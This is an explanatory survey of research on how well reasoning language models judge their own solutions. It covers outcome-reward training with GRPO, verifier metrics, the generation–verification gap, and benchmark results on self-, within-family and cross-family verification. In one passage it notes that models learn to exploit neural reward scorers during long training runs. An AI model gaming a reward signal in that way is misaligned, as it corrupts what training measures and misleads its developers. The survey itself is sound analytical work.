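# How accurately reasoning models judge their own solutions

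## What self-verification is and how its accuracy is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the chain of thought, the model tries an approach, calculates, sometimes backtracks, and then commits to a result. Self-verification means giving the same model its finished solution in a new prompt and asking whether the solution is correct. Researchers call a model the solver when it writes a solution and the verifier when it judges one.

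A reliable verdict would have at least two uses. A user with no answer key could sample several solutions and keep one that the verifier accepts. A developer could train a model on its own solutions, using only those that pass its own check. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop as the core of most self-improvement methods. Neither use works if the verifier accepts too many wrong solutions, and researchers disagree about how often reasoning models do that. Some think a model that is good at solving problems is also good at judging solutions, including its own. Others think a reasoning model has already done most of its checking while solving, so a later verdict adds little and the model tends to accept its own mistakes. Much of the dispute depends on how these models learn and which number is used to measure how good a verifier is.

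### Learning from outcomes

Outcome-reward training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a set of problems with known answers. The model writes several complete solutions to each problem. A simple program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference answer, or, for a coding problem, runs the code against test cases. A correct solution gets a reward of, say, 1, and a wrong one gets 0. Training then updates the model's weights to make the higher-scoring solutions more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with new problems.

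The best documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues trained without first showing it worked examples (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. The team rewarded it only for correct results and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. They did not use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers in long training runs. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are single numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

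The algorithm behind this run is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each solution with the other solutions to the same problem. If solution $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions in the group. A positive advantage means reinforcement and a negative one means the opposite. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the correct ones get only +0.26 and the lone failure gets −3.87. If all 16 agree, right or wrong, nobody beats the average and the problem teaches the model nothing. This dependence on peers is why, according to the textbook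 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than older methods.

In the outcome version of GRPO, every token of a solution receives the same advantage. In a solution with the right final answer, a line where the model catches an arithmetic error is therefore reinforced exactly as much as a line of padding. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores each step, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such scores. Its training therefore reinforces checking only to the extent that checking tends to accompany correct answers. It doesn't reward verdicts on finished solutions, because the model never gives any during training.

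Developers could reward verdicts directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep GRPO but change the task. The prompt contains a problem and one of the model's own solutions, and the reward depends on whether the model's verdict matches the true label. They also put equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in each batch. Otherwise, most solutions would be wrong early in training and most would be right later, so a model could earn a lot of reward by repeating one verdict.

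### In-line checks, verdicts and pairwise choices

People use the word "verification" for three activities that need separate names, because evidence about one of them may not carry over to another.

In-line checking happens inside the chain of thought, before the model commits to an answer. Guo and colleagues saw it emerge in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although training did not specifically reward it. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent during training, and in one transcript the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and starts again. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this spontaneous verification, to distinguish it from forced verification, which is done in response to a new prompt. They detect it by searching for phrases such as "let me check", "hold on" and "that's wrong". This method is crude, because a model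 can write "let me check" and then check nothing, but it works on any model whose chain of thought is visible. The solver's accuracy already includes any effect of in-line checking.

A separate verdict is given on a completed solution. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the prompt tells the verifier that it is a teacher evaluating a student's answer, and asks for an analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt does not mention that the student may be the verifier itself, so if a model is lenient toward its own work, it is not because it was told the work was its own. Other experiments collect a score instead. Song and colleagues asked for a mark from 1 to 10 in one variant, and in another they measured the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". Either score needs a cut-off before it can be used to filter solutions, and the choice of cut-off matters because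 the most common mark was 10 for every model they tested.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two solutions and picks the better one. Song and colleagues ran this as a knock-out tournament among samples from the same model. The order of presentation can sway the judge, and in their tournaments models slightly preferred the solution shown first, with an average probability of 0.56. Guo and colleagues, who needed pairwise judgments for training on general requests, queried the judge four times per pair in randomised order, averaged the scores, and dropped pairs whose scores were too close. A more serious limitation is that the judge doesn't have to say whether either solution is right, and must pick one even if both are wrong. Tests of self-preference, a judge's choice of its own response over another model's, are often pairwise, and their results do not convert directly into error rates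 for verdicts.

### Error rates and what a filter adds

A verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a correct solution and accepting a wrong one. The true positive rate $t$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A perfect verifier has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$. Verifier accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on both rates and on the probability $p$ that the solver is right. It equals $pt + (1-p)(1-f)$.

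A user who filters solutions cares about something else, namely how often an accepted solution is correct. This is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The numerator counts correct solutions that pass and the denominator counts everything that passes. Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's accuracy from this and call the result verifier gain. The idea behind it is rejection sampling: draw solutions until the verifier accepts one, and submit that one. With unlimited draws the submitted answer is right about as often as precision indicates, so the gain is what the verifier has added. (Their own resampling experiments, with up to ten attempts per problem, bear the measure out fairly well.)

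A verifier with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.5$ accepts 95% of correct solutions and half of wrong ones. If it checks 1,000 solutions from a solver with 90% accuracy, it accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Precision is 855/905, or about 0.945, a gain of 4.5 points over the solver's accuracy. If the same verifier checks 1,000 solutions from a solver with 50% accuracy, it accepts 475 of the 500 correct ones and 250 of the 500 wrong ones. Precision is then 475/725, or about 0.655, a gain of 15.5 points, which is more than three times as large.

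Odds make it clearer what stays the same. The verifier multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by $t/f$, here 1.9. Odds of 9 to 1 become 17.1 to 1, and even odds become 1.9 to 1. The formula for the gain can also be rearranged as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

which shows that a filter helps whenever $t$ exceeds $f$, and that the help shrinks to nothing as the solver approaches perfection. It follows that a small verifier gain for a strong model is weak evidence of poor judgment. One has to look at $t$ and $f$ as well.

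Accuracy can be even more misleading. A verifier that accepts everything has $t = f = 1$. On the 90% solver, its verdicts are right 90% of the time, even though it doesn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The verifier from the example scores only 90.5% there. The table compares both with a strict verifier that rejects half of all correct solutions but accepts only one wrong solution in twenty.

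| Verifier | Solver accuracy | Verifier accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient ($t=0.95$, $f=0.5$) | 90% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.5 points |
| Lenient | 50% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 15.5 points |
| Accepts everything ($t=f=1$) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Strict ($t=0.5$, $f=0.05$) | 90% | 54.5% | 98.9% | 8.9 points |
| Strict | 50% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 40.9 points |

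When the solver is right 90% of the time, the strict verifier is barely more accurate than a coin flip, yet it raises the accuracy of accepted solutions about twice as much as the lenient verifier does. It also requires more sampling, about 2.2 draws per accepted solution compared with 1.1 for the lenient one.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses two partial corrections. The first subtracts the accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict from the verifier's accuracy, so accepting every answer from a solver that is right 90% of the time scores zero. The second is balanced accuracy, the average of $t$ and $1-f$, which doesn't depend on how good the solver is. Both corrections deal with the trivial verifier, but a user can't choose between filters with either one, since the lenient and strict verifiers have the same balanced accuracy, 72.5%.

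Verifier gain can also mislead, because the calculation above pools all solutions as if every problem were equally hard for the solver. Suppose instead that a solver always gets half of the problems right and never gets the other half. Its accuracy is 50%, and the lenient verifier's pooled gain is still 15.5 points. But resampling would not raise accuracy, because the solver already gets the easy problems right, and on each hard problem it would keep producing wrong solutions until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues state that they assume the solver has some chance of success, and they recommend the measure mainly for comparing solver-verifier pairs, which seems the right use of it.

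### Two meanings of "generation–verification gap"

Much of the literature uses the phrase "generation–verification gap", which loosely means the difference between how well a model produces correct solutions and how well it judges them. Authors differ on which ability they think is stronger. Davidson and colleagues point out that the phrase is applied to quite different things, from recalling facts to appreciating prose, usually with the assumption that judging is easier. Chen and colleagues describe a "capability asymmetry" in the other direction, in which models produce good solutions but remain weak at verifying their own answers. Comparing raw scores doesn't show which ability is stronger, because random guessing gets about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no verdicts and close to zero on questions with open answers. A model with 40% accuracy at solving and 55% at judging has therefore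 not shown that it judges better than it solves.

The narrower meaning comes from Song and colleagues, who define the gap as an improvement. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of solver $f$, and let $f[w]$ be the same solver after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted its samples. Then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

and for self-verification $g$ is $f$ itself. In their experiments they drew 128 solutions per problem, collected one verification for each, kept those that passed, and compared accuracy before and after. With yes-or-no verdicts this is nearly the same thing as verifier gain. The difference is that the filtering happens problem by problem, so for the solver that succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest, this gap is zero, as it should be.

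Song and colleagues point out that an absolute gap is unfair to strong solvers. A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's improvement by the room left for improvement. In the worked example, if all problems are equally hard, the lenient verifier recovers 4.5 of a possible 10 points (45%) for the 90% solver and 15.5 of a possible 50 (31%) for the 50% solver, so the stronger solver has the larger relative gap despite its smaller absolute gap. The absolute gap shows how much a second pass improves a product, while the relative gap is a better measure of how well the verifier handles the errors that remain.

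Another variant does not require verdicts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts a positive gap whenever some procedure for selecting one of $n$ candidates is right more often than a single sample, and it uses majority vote as the procedure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has a sizeable gap by that standard, since majority voting raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%. This improvement shows that the model's errors scatter more than its correct answers do, but it is not evidence that the model can judge whether a single solution is right.

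### Why checking can be easier than solving

The usual reason to expect good verifiers comes from computer science. A satisfiability problem gives a list of conditions, such as "a or not b or d", and asks for an assignment of true and false to the variables that meets them all. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the list. Sudoku is similar: filling a large grid may require a long search, while checking a filled one means reading its rows, columns and boxes for repeats. (Nobody has proved that the search is unavoidable; that is the P versus NP problem. Most computer scientists believe it is.)

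It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. Song and colleagues tested base models from 2024 and earlier, which had no later instruction or reasoning training, on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Only the largest benefited from filtering their own solutions. Filtering added 17 points to the 8.8% accuracy of Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, but roughly nothing to that of the three smaller Qwen-2 models. A model can still make mistakes when carrying out an easy check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during training but very little Sudoku, though they admit that this explanation is after the fact. The puzzles in such tests are also small. Lu and colleagues used at most eight variables in their satisfiability problems, which makes at most 256 assignments, so exponential growth can't be the whole explanation for the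 larger gains they found there.

Other tasks offer no cheap check. To verify the product of two four-by-four matrices, the natural method is to multiply them again, and Lu and colleagues class the task as one without a shortcut. (For large matrices there is a randomised test, due to Freivalds, that is much cheaper than multiplying again.)

The evidence is mixed on whether recalling a fact is another such case. A model that doesn't know the answer would seem to have no basis for judging one, and Song and colleagues found that the Qwen-2 models gained less than one point from filtering on trivia questions, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. But Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. Newer commercial models showed the same pattern. When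 asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort was right half the time, yet it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

These findings are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, and as they note, rejecting "banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which it had found plausible enough to give. This difference matters beyond trivia, because a false positive rate measured on planted errors may be much lower than the rate on a model's own errors.

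Math problems with a single final answer fall somewhere between Sudoku and trivia in how easily a solution can be checked. Lu and colleagues found that verification brings larger gains on AIME and grade-school word problems, as it does on Sudoku and satisfiability, than on questions that depend on knowledge. But a quick check of a math answer is often only partial. For example, the nested-root problem in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero transcript is to find the sum of all real solutions. Substituting a claimed solution into the equation confirms it in a line or two but doesn't show whether there are others. To determine that, a verifier has to follow the argument step by step or solve the problem again, and a model checking its own work may well repeat its original mistake.

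## The view that strong solvers are also strong verifiers

Judging a solution draws on much the same knowledge as producing one. A solver has to know a theorem's conditions to use it properly, and a verifier has to know them to notice that a proof uses the theorem where they don't hold. The verifier also has less work to do, because the solver has already picked an approach, set up the equations and carried out the calculations, and the verifier only has to look for a step that fails. If training makes a model better at mathematics, one would expect both abilities to grow, with judging somewhat ahead.

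When a problem has no quick check, a strong solver can also solve it again and compare answers. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 90% of the time. By re-solving, it would accept 90% of correct solutions, and it would accept a wrong one only if it reached the same wrong answer. That may be rare when the solution comes from a different model, but it is more common when a model judges its own work. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40% would accept 60% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.5. Still, re-solving becomes more reliable as the solver improves, which supports the view that strong solvers are also strong verifiers.

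Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), found a strong positive correlation across models between solving accuracy and judging accuracy, but the correlation doesn't show how many errors a strong solver misses when judging.

### Gains from filtering grew with scale

Song and colleagues tested the expectation on Qwen, Llama and Yi base models from 2024 and earlier. The models wrote solutions to 1,320 grade-school word problems and 5,000 competition problems, then filtered their own solutions. The researchers compared the results with pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in each model's initial training on text. When a model explained its judgment and then gave a mark from 1 to 10, the relative gap (the share of the possible improvement that filtering achieves) rose steadily with compute. The researchers conjecture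 that the gap rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount, and that this amount differs between model families. Almost no verification method improved the smallest models' results.

The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, filtering by marks added 2.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. The relative gap also tends to rise with the solver's accuracy even if the verifier's error rates stay the same, as it did for the lenient verifier in the earlier example. Larger models solve more problems, so better solving alone may explain some of the trend in the relative gap.

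Song and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second experiment by keeping the solver fixed and changing only the verifier, using Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models of several sizes. Larger verifiers produced larger gains from the same solver, which is good evidence that judgment itself improved with scale. When they kept the verifier fixed and strengthened the solver, the gains shrank. They attribute this to stronger solvers making errors that are harder to detect. That is plausible, but absolute gains also shrink when a solver makes fewer errors.

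They also trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each on the solutions that passed its own checks, and repeated the process. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for all four sizes. Larger models therefore made better use of their own verdicts at the start, but not for longer. None of these models had reasoning training, and later experiments on reasoning models suggest the opposite.

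### Problem difficulty and the verifier's own ability

The gain from filtering depends on both the solver's accuracy and the verifier's two error rates. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates separately. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions that test knowledge and 901 that test reasoning in ordinary language, each 64 times. Every model then judged samples of solutions from all 15 models without seeing the reference answers. The samples had equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions where possible. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the solvers. The main experiments used ordinary instruction-tuned models that did not write a long chain of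 thought first.

Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions when problems were easier, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. This seems to be because verifiers often fall back on solving the problem again, and reject correct solutions when their own answers are wrong.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to have the same contents again. Bob's bag holds six balls when he picks, and two of them are the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, as verifier, repeated the correct count of six outcomes, two of them favourable. But it then claimed that Bob must return one specific ball, gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

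Zhou and colleagues had another model check GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes in the solutions it had worked out for comparison. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. Re-solving can even produce verdicts that are worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and a verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, because none matches its own answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong solutions, because each has picked one of the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct solutions (0%) and on wrong ones (about 50%), is then about 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on their hardest language-reasoning problems, and they give a similar explanation.

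Averaged over all problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve them, as the optimistic view predicts, but the relationship was clearest for problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation was above 0.9. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. In the easiest band, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly all the problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points.

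The result on easy problems is more surprising. A model that solves nearly every problem could get nearly every verdict right by solving the problem again and comparing answers, but at least one of these two models did considerably worse. Evidently, a model that can find the right answer can still misjudge a persuasive wrong solution if it follows the argument instead of working independently.

### Errors by stronger solvers are harder to detect

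Wrong solutions were much more likely to pass verification when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would have multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 3.1 for Llama's solutions and only 1.2 for Qwen3's.

Zhou and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty, which could otherwise explain the drop because strong solvers tend to fail on hard problems. They used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per problem from each solver. Qwen2.5-72B's drop may be partly due to its judging another Qwen model, but nearly all 15 verifiers showed the same pattern in all three kinds of task.

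The wrong solutions suggest why. Asked for the probability that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case with the even ones and concluded that the probability was 1. A verifier can catch such a contradiction without knowing the right answer. Zhou and colleagues used a model to look for contradictions, elementary mathematical mistakes and missing answers in wrong solutions, and found fewer in those from stronger solvers. A strong solver more often overlooks a case early on and then reasons consistently from there, which gives the verifier fewer contradictions to catch.

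Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking modes, also detected fewer errors when the solver was stronger, although the decline looks milder. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors as problems got easier, so long reasoning helped them on some problems. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's justifications separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and reports a related pattern for seven solvers, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to rank near the bottom on this measure, mainly because of how they justified wrong answers.

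These results complicate the optimistic argument when applied to self-verification. As a model improves, it becomes a better verifier, but its own errors also become harder to find. It will catch a larger share of its mistakes than before if its judgment improves faster than its errors become harder to find, and a smaller share if its judgment improves more slowly. The general claim that judging is easier than solving isn't enough to predict which will happen.

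A strong verifier can close much of the gap between a weak solver and a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions. The small model Qwen3-4B got 93.8% of the same problems right alone and 95.4% after filtering by GPT-4o, while GPT-4o got 95.2% when it solved them itself. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens per verdict and 482 per solution, so judging was clearly less work. But with strong solvers, filtering added at most about ten points, and GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

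### Frontier models judging their own proofs

The best evidence that strong solvers are also strong verifiers comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 80 recent problems from ten mathematical competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, to GPT-5 at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a verifier could not simply compare final answers. After discarding unsuitable responses, the researchers had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

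Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. Annotators accepted a step only if it was correct and sufficiently justified, and they marked it wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own logic was sound. They accepted 58% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

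Each model then judged its own solutions step by step. For every problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the solve rate, the share of steps the model got right, with the verification rate, the share of steps on which its verdict agreed with the annotators. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers plot these rates for individual problems, but their error rates for all 200 solutions indicate the size of the difference. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 87.8% of steps, Gemini on 84.1% and Claude on 74.9%, while 58.1% of the steps were correct. The researchers conclude that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

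Beating the solve rate is an easy test to pass, however. A verifier that accepts every step agrees with the annotators exactly as often as the steps are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. If $p$, $t$ and $f$ now refer to steps instead of whole solutions, then

$$\text{verification rate} - \text{solve rate} = (1-p)(1-f) - p(1-t)$$

The first term on the right counts the wrong steps that the verifier rejects, and the second counts the correct steps that it rejects. To come out ahead, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of correct steps, so it would have needed to reject only 3.5% of the wrong ones.

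The labelling rule makes the comparison even easier. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on that error, the solve rate is 30%. A verifier that spots the error and follows the rule labels all ten steps correctly, and seven of those labels depend on finding that one error.

The table shows how the three models and a weaker one, Llama-3.3-70B, did on all 200 solutions, including those by other models. The last two columns cover only the 158 solutions with at least one error. The agreement figures and the shares of first errors located are calculated from the rates Pandit and colleagues report.

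| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Agreement with annotators | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% | 58.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 0% |

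Llama-3.3-70B beat the 58.1% baseline even though it missed nine out of ten wrong steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 was comfortably above the baseline despite missing more than half of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, and the view that strong solvers are also strong verifiers fits their results reasonably well. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 fully correct solutions and only 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 21% before filtering. The figure after filtering was 69% for Gemini and 39% for Claude.

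A model can reject a flawed solution without understanding what is wrong with it, because marking any one step as wrong is enough. GPT-5 rejected 148 flawed solutions, but in 41 of them the first step it marked as wrong was not the first actual error. This hardly matters for discarding bad solutions, but it matters a good deal for repairing them or for training a model on step-by-step feedback.

The results above combine each model's verdicts on all three models' solutions. In its own solutions, Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps, compared with 85.1% in GPT-5's, and it was worse at rejecting wrong steps than it was in the other two models' solutions. Gemini could be lenient toward itself, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find. Claude was the weakest solver, and its errors were the easiest for all three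 models to detect, as one would expect. But stronger solvers did not always make errors that were harder to catch. GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini, yet its errors were easier to catch.

Among the language models that Pandit and colleagues tested as verifiers, those better at solving hard problems generally caught more errors, which partly supports the optimistic view. Nearly all the models accepted most correct steps. Size alone made little difference. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 57% of wrong steps, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger but does not reason at length, rejected 15%. More reasoning during judging also helped. Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high effort increased its balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of the shares of correct steps accepted and wrong steps rejected, from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts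 from gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, perhaps because checking a proof requires following it in order.

### Solving and judging in 2026 models

Results on newer models support the claim that judging takes less ability than solving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on judging proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. Averaged over several prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, a modest spread given how much the models differ in size and in their ability to solve such problems. The smaller models did worse almost entirely because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 points on average. They rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger models did.

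The best available solver is not necessarily the best verifier. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares models on both writing and judging advanced proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 and 40.0 on the two measures of proof writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46.5 and 17.8. As verifiers, both accepted at least 94% of valid proofs, but Opus also accepted 62% of invalid ones, compared with 51% for Gemini.

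## The view that reasoning models gain little from checking their own work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 to review their answers and try again, and all four became less accurate. GPT-4, for example, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school word problems after two rounds. Earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which a user without an answer key can't do.

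None of those models had learned to reason at length. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which also appeared as *Beyond Solving*, Lu and colleagues found that strong reasoning models add the least when they judge their own solutions and the most when they judge those of other model families. One might expect nearly the opposite, that a model that corrects itself in its chain of thought would also be better at reviewing a finished solution.

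### Verification within and across families

The study compares self-verification with two alternatives. In within-family verification, a model judges solutions from a larger or smaller model in the same series. In cross-family verification, the solver and verifier come from different series, such as Llama and Qwen.

The appendix lists 37 open models, of which 21 had post-training (later instruction or reasoning training) and 16 are base models without it. The main text counts 12 base models, apparently because it leaves out the four from Llama 3. The post-trained models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and include six from Qwen3, seven from Qwen2.5, four from Llama 3 and four from DeepSeek. If each post-trained model judges solutions from all 21, including its own, there are 441 pairs of solver and verifier. In 21 of these a model checks its own work, 96 pair different models from the same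 family, and 324 pair models from different families.

Three of the nine benchmarks are the satisfiability, Sudoku and matrix problems described earlier. Two more are grade-school math word problems and 963 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. The other four contain multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and the social sciences.

In all three settings, models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. In self-verification, this correlation partly follows from how accuracy is calculated, so it supports the optimistic view less than it seems to. If all 21 models accepted every solution they wrote, each model's verdict accuracy would equal its solving accuracy, and the two would be perfectly correlated.

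Stronger solvers, however, had higher false positive rates on solutions from themselves or their own model family, meaning they accepted more of the wrong ones. Verifier gain was lowest when models checked their own solutions and highest when they checked those from other families. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models could improve their own results somewhat, but the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, which reason at length, could hardly do so at all. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to models already checking their work as they solve a problem, and they advise against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers.

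The study counts pairs of a DeepSeek model and a Qwen2.5 model as cross-family, even though both models started from closely related weights. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate solutions by its much larger R1. There are 56 of these pairs, about one in six of the cross-family total. If shared ancestry makes verifiers lenient, the true difference between families is somewhat larger than in the study's averages.

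### Before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen models with their base versions. Post-training raised solver accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models more likely to accept their own solutions, whether right or wrong, and they gained less from filtering those solutions themselves. Cross-family verification improved considerably, especially for Qwen3.

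The cross-family result is more informative than the self-verification result. In cross-family verification, the verifier changes while the solvers stay roughly the same, so a larger gain is good evidence of better judgment. In self-verification, post-training changes both the solver and the verifier. A model could become a better judge and still show a smaller gain and a higher false positive rate, because it makes fewer mistakes and those that remain may be harder to spot.

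The comparison also doesn't isolate outcome-reward training. Lu and colleagues treat it mainly as a test of GRPO, which both Qwen families use. But the post-trained models have also learned to follow instructions, and Qwen trained its smaller Qwen3 models largely to imitate bigger ones. Separating these influences would require a controlled training run. Low self-verification accuracy isn't inevitable in any case, since Chen and colleagues made even small models much better at judging their own solutions by training them on verdicts.

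### Similarity between solver and verifier

Lu and colleagues suspected that verifiers are more lenient toward models in their own family because they favour solutions that resemble what they would have written themselves. To test this, they took the three smallest post-trained models from each family, 12 in all. Each solver has two other models in its family and nine outside it, which gives 24 within-family and 108 cross-family pairs.

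They used a sentence-embedding model, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ measures this:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each pair of models, Lu and colleagues compared the two models' solutions to each problem and averaged the results.

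Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when they were more similar to the solver, both within and across families. Cross-family gains also fell as similarity rose, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. Lu and colleagues left out self-verification because it would have given them only one data point per model.

This correlation could help someone choose a verifier, but it can't show that resemblance causes leniency. Accurate models resemble each other partly because they both write correct solutions, so highly similar pairs may tend to include strong solvers, whose few errors are hard to detect and leave little room for improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Even on those questions, errors were more alike when the models were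 individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

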